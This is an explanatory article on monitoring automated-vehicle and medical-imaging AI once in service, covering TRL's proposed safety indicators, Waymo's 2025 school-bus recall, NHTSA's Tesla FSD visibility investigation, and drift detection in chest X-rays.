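Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800 is law. A company can follow either one voluntarily or because a customer's contract requires it. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI in road vehicles and covers measures during both development and operation.

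### TRL's indicators for Britain

Two years before the Act, the Department for Transport commissioned the research company TRL to propose indicators for vehicles in use. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a measure, which describes a single event such as a collision, from an SPI, which combines many events. To turn measures into an SPI, analysts collect them over time, remove false positives, separate the data by conditions that affect risk, and divide by exposure. One such SPI is the number of collisions of a given type in the last million miles.

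This is a sliding window defined by distance, so the time it covers depends on how much the fleet drives. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it would fill the window in three and a half days. A trial of 20 shuttles that each drove 20,000 miles a year would need two and a half years, during which the software would probably change several times.

Under TRL's proposal, manufacturers would calculate the SPIs, and a regulator would compare them with human driving and with the fleet's own past performance. If the results were poor, the regulator could impose new requirements. Perren and colleagues do not propose an overall safety target, because they treat the acceptable level of risk as a political decision. They also expect different operational design domains to need different targets.

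The proposal has two gaps that only data from service can fill. Nobody had established how well the leading indicators predict harm. Comparable data on human drivers were also scarce, because nobody systematically records their near misses. Perren and colleagues therefore suggest recording ordinary drivers in similar conditions. They also want reports from police and the public alongside the vehicles' own data, because a vehicle may not detect some events that matter.

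### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Most of the dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

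| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases new software, which most vehicles receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring records the first known event |
| 25 September | Police issue the first of 12 related citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers analyse "increased rates of events" and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent software update |
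| 5–17 November | Waymo updates its vehicles in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 passings |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |

The software already had a feature that kept the vehicles from blocking buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it sometimes treated a vehicle as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, and the vehicle drove on. An error rate for detecting buses would probably not have revealed this, because the vehicle had detected the bus. Waymo needed an indicator for the broader claim that the vehicle stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm.

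Waymo's analysis of "increased rates" shows that the company compared event rates over time, which makes this the clearest of these cases of windowed monitoring in service. But the recall report does not give the normal rate, the higher rate, the window, any alarm threshold, or the number of events that occurred before the engineers started their analysis. Waymo decided to release an update 38 days after the first event, and every vehicle had it 18 days later. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

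Other people noticed the problem independently. NHTSA acted on media reports of a single event in Atlanta, in which a robotaxi stopped for a bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably had similar incidents before. The Atlanta event happened on 22 September, the date of Waymo's first known event, but neither document states whether they were the same event.

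Austin's school district found its cases only after it heard about those in Atlanta. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that no bus driver had told the district about a Waymo vehicle. Staff discovered the passings by reviewing video from cameras on the buses' stop arms, which did not depend on what the robotaxi had recognised.

A simple indicator can work on counts this small. If vehicles in one city normally passed a stopped bus once every four weeks, an alarm set to trigger at four passings in a four-week window would be false in about 2% of windows. If the rate rose to 1.5 a week, roughly what Austin reported, a four-week window at that rate would trigger the alarm about 85% of the time. The normal rate here is invented, and the calculation works only if someone records every passing promptly, whereas Austin found its cases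 weeks later.

### Did the update work?

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin Independent School District told Waymo that five of the 19 passings had occurred after the company said on 5 November that it had updated the software. The district concluded that the updates were not working and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

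The figures justify concern but do not show that the update had failed. The district's average of 1.5 passings a week implies about 1.3 a week before the assurance, compared with 2.3 a week in the 15 days after it. If the rate had stayed at 1.3, the chance of five or more passings in those 15 days would have been 16%. The last vehicles did not receive the update until 17 November, so some of the five passings may have involved the old software.

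A fair test of the update would count only passings of stopped school buses by updated vehicles, and would exclude school holidays, when there are few buses to pass. If the update had made no difference and passings had continued at 1.3 a week, the probability of three weeks with none would be about 2%. The best measure would be passings per encounter with a stopped school bus, not per mile or per week.

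Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses after the update, and at least one case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an event in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

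If Waymo had monitored only the error it had corrected, it could have counted this event as a success for the update. An indicator for the broader claim would have counted it as a failure, whether the software or the assistant was at fault. The event also shows why a comparison with human drivers can be too lenient, since five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. However, the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the year after the update contained roughly 36 weeks of school. If both periods had the same number of incidents, the weekly rate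 would have dropped by about three-quarters. The problem therefore persisted after the update, but the update may still have made incidents less frequent.

Waymo answered that it had improved the vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. That period included the summer holidays. Citations also undercount passings, because someone has to record the vehicle and the authorities have to act. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while school officials in Austin and Atlanta recorded a total of 25 passings, though some of these may have had other causes.

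### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The Tesla investigation concerns a runtime monitor that may fail in the same conditions as the perception system it is supposed to check. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software to detect when camera visibility became too poor and warn the driver.

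NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation is still open, so these findings about a possible defect are preliminary.

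If the findings hold, a count of the monitor's warnings would underestimate perception errors in glare, as happens when a monitor misses the same people as the detector. Engineers need an independent record of poor visibility, such as reviewed video, to count the times the monitor should have warned but did not.

The published record shows a need for windowed monitoring but contains no evidence that Tesla used it to detect the problem. Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if the nine were a representative sample, the Wilson interval for that share would run from 12% to 65%, so the data give little indication of how often the update would help.

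Nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA does not give the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the number of vehicles under investigation has risen from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

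In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the regulator asks Tesla for much of the missing information:

- the distance driven each month since July 2024, separately for FSD, other assistance modes and manual driving;
- the time from when an obscured view first appears to when the system recognises it, and from recognition to a warning;
- the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
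- the definition of "regressions", a metric that Tesla uses in internal documents about the system's performance.

Answers to these questions would let engineers measure the degradation monitor's detection delay. To calculate a crash rate in glare, NHTSA would also need to know how far the vehicles drove with FSD in glare. The total distance driven with FSD would be a poor denominator because most driving takes place in better conditions. The letter does not set a maximum delay or a minimum detection distance, so NHTSA would have to decide whether Tesla's results were good enough.

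### Drift in chest X-rays

Hospitals face the same question when they use neural networks to read X-rays. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore and colleagues tested whether drift detectors could detect the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and artificial changes to the data. They found that monitoring a model's performance was not a good way to detect changes in the data, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the characteristics of the patients.

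This result supports using separate indicators for errors and for changes in the inputs. The dependence on sample size also means that a small clinic and a large hospital may need windows of different lengths. The experiments used existing data, so they do not show how quickly hospital staff would have noticed an alarm or how staff would have responded.

### What operators publish

Waymo's recall report shows that the company monitors its fleet, compares event rates and has a Field Safety Committee that can order an urgent update. The published documents on Tesla show that it tracks a metric called "regressions". None of these documents gives an SPI with its claim, window, threshold and false-alarm rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo's 38-day delay resulted from a long window, a high threshold, late reports or the time needed to find the cause.

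Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect in about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove some 14 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Nobody outside the company can calculate from these totals how much the rate rose, because no comparable figure from before the August release is public. They also cannot calculate the risk per encounter, because Waymo's recall report does not include the number of stopped school buses its vehicles met.

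New rules may give regulators better information without making much more public. Under TRL's proposal, for example, the regulator would share the comparison with human driving only with the manufacturer concerned and publish combined statistics for all the vehicles. Researchers could follow the overall safety of automated vehicles, but could not check whether a particular company's alarms come early enough or how many are false.
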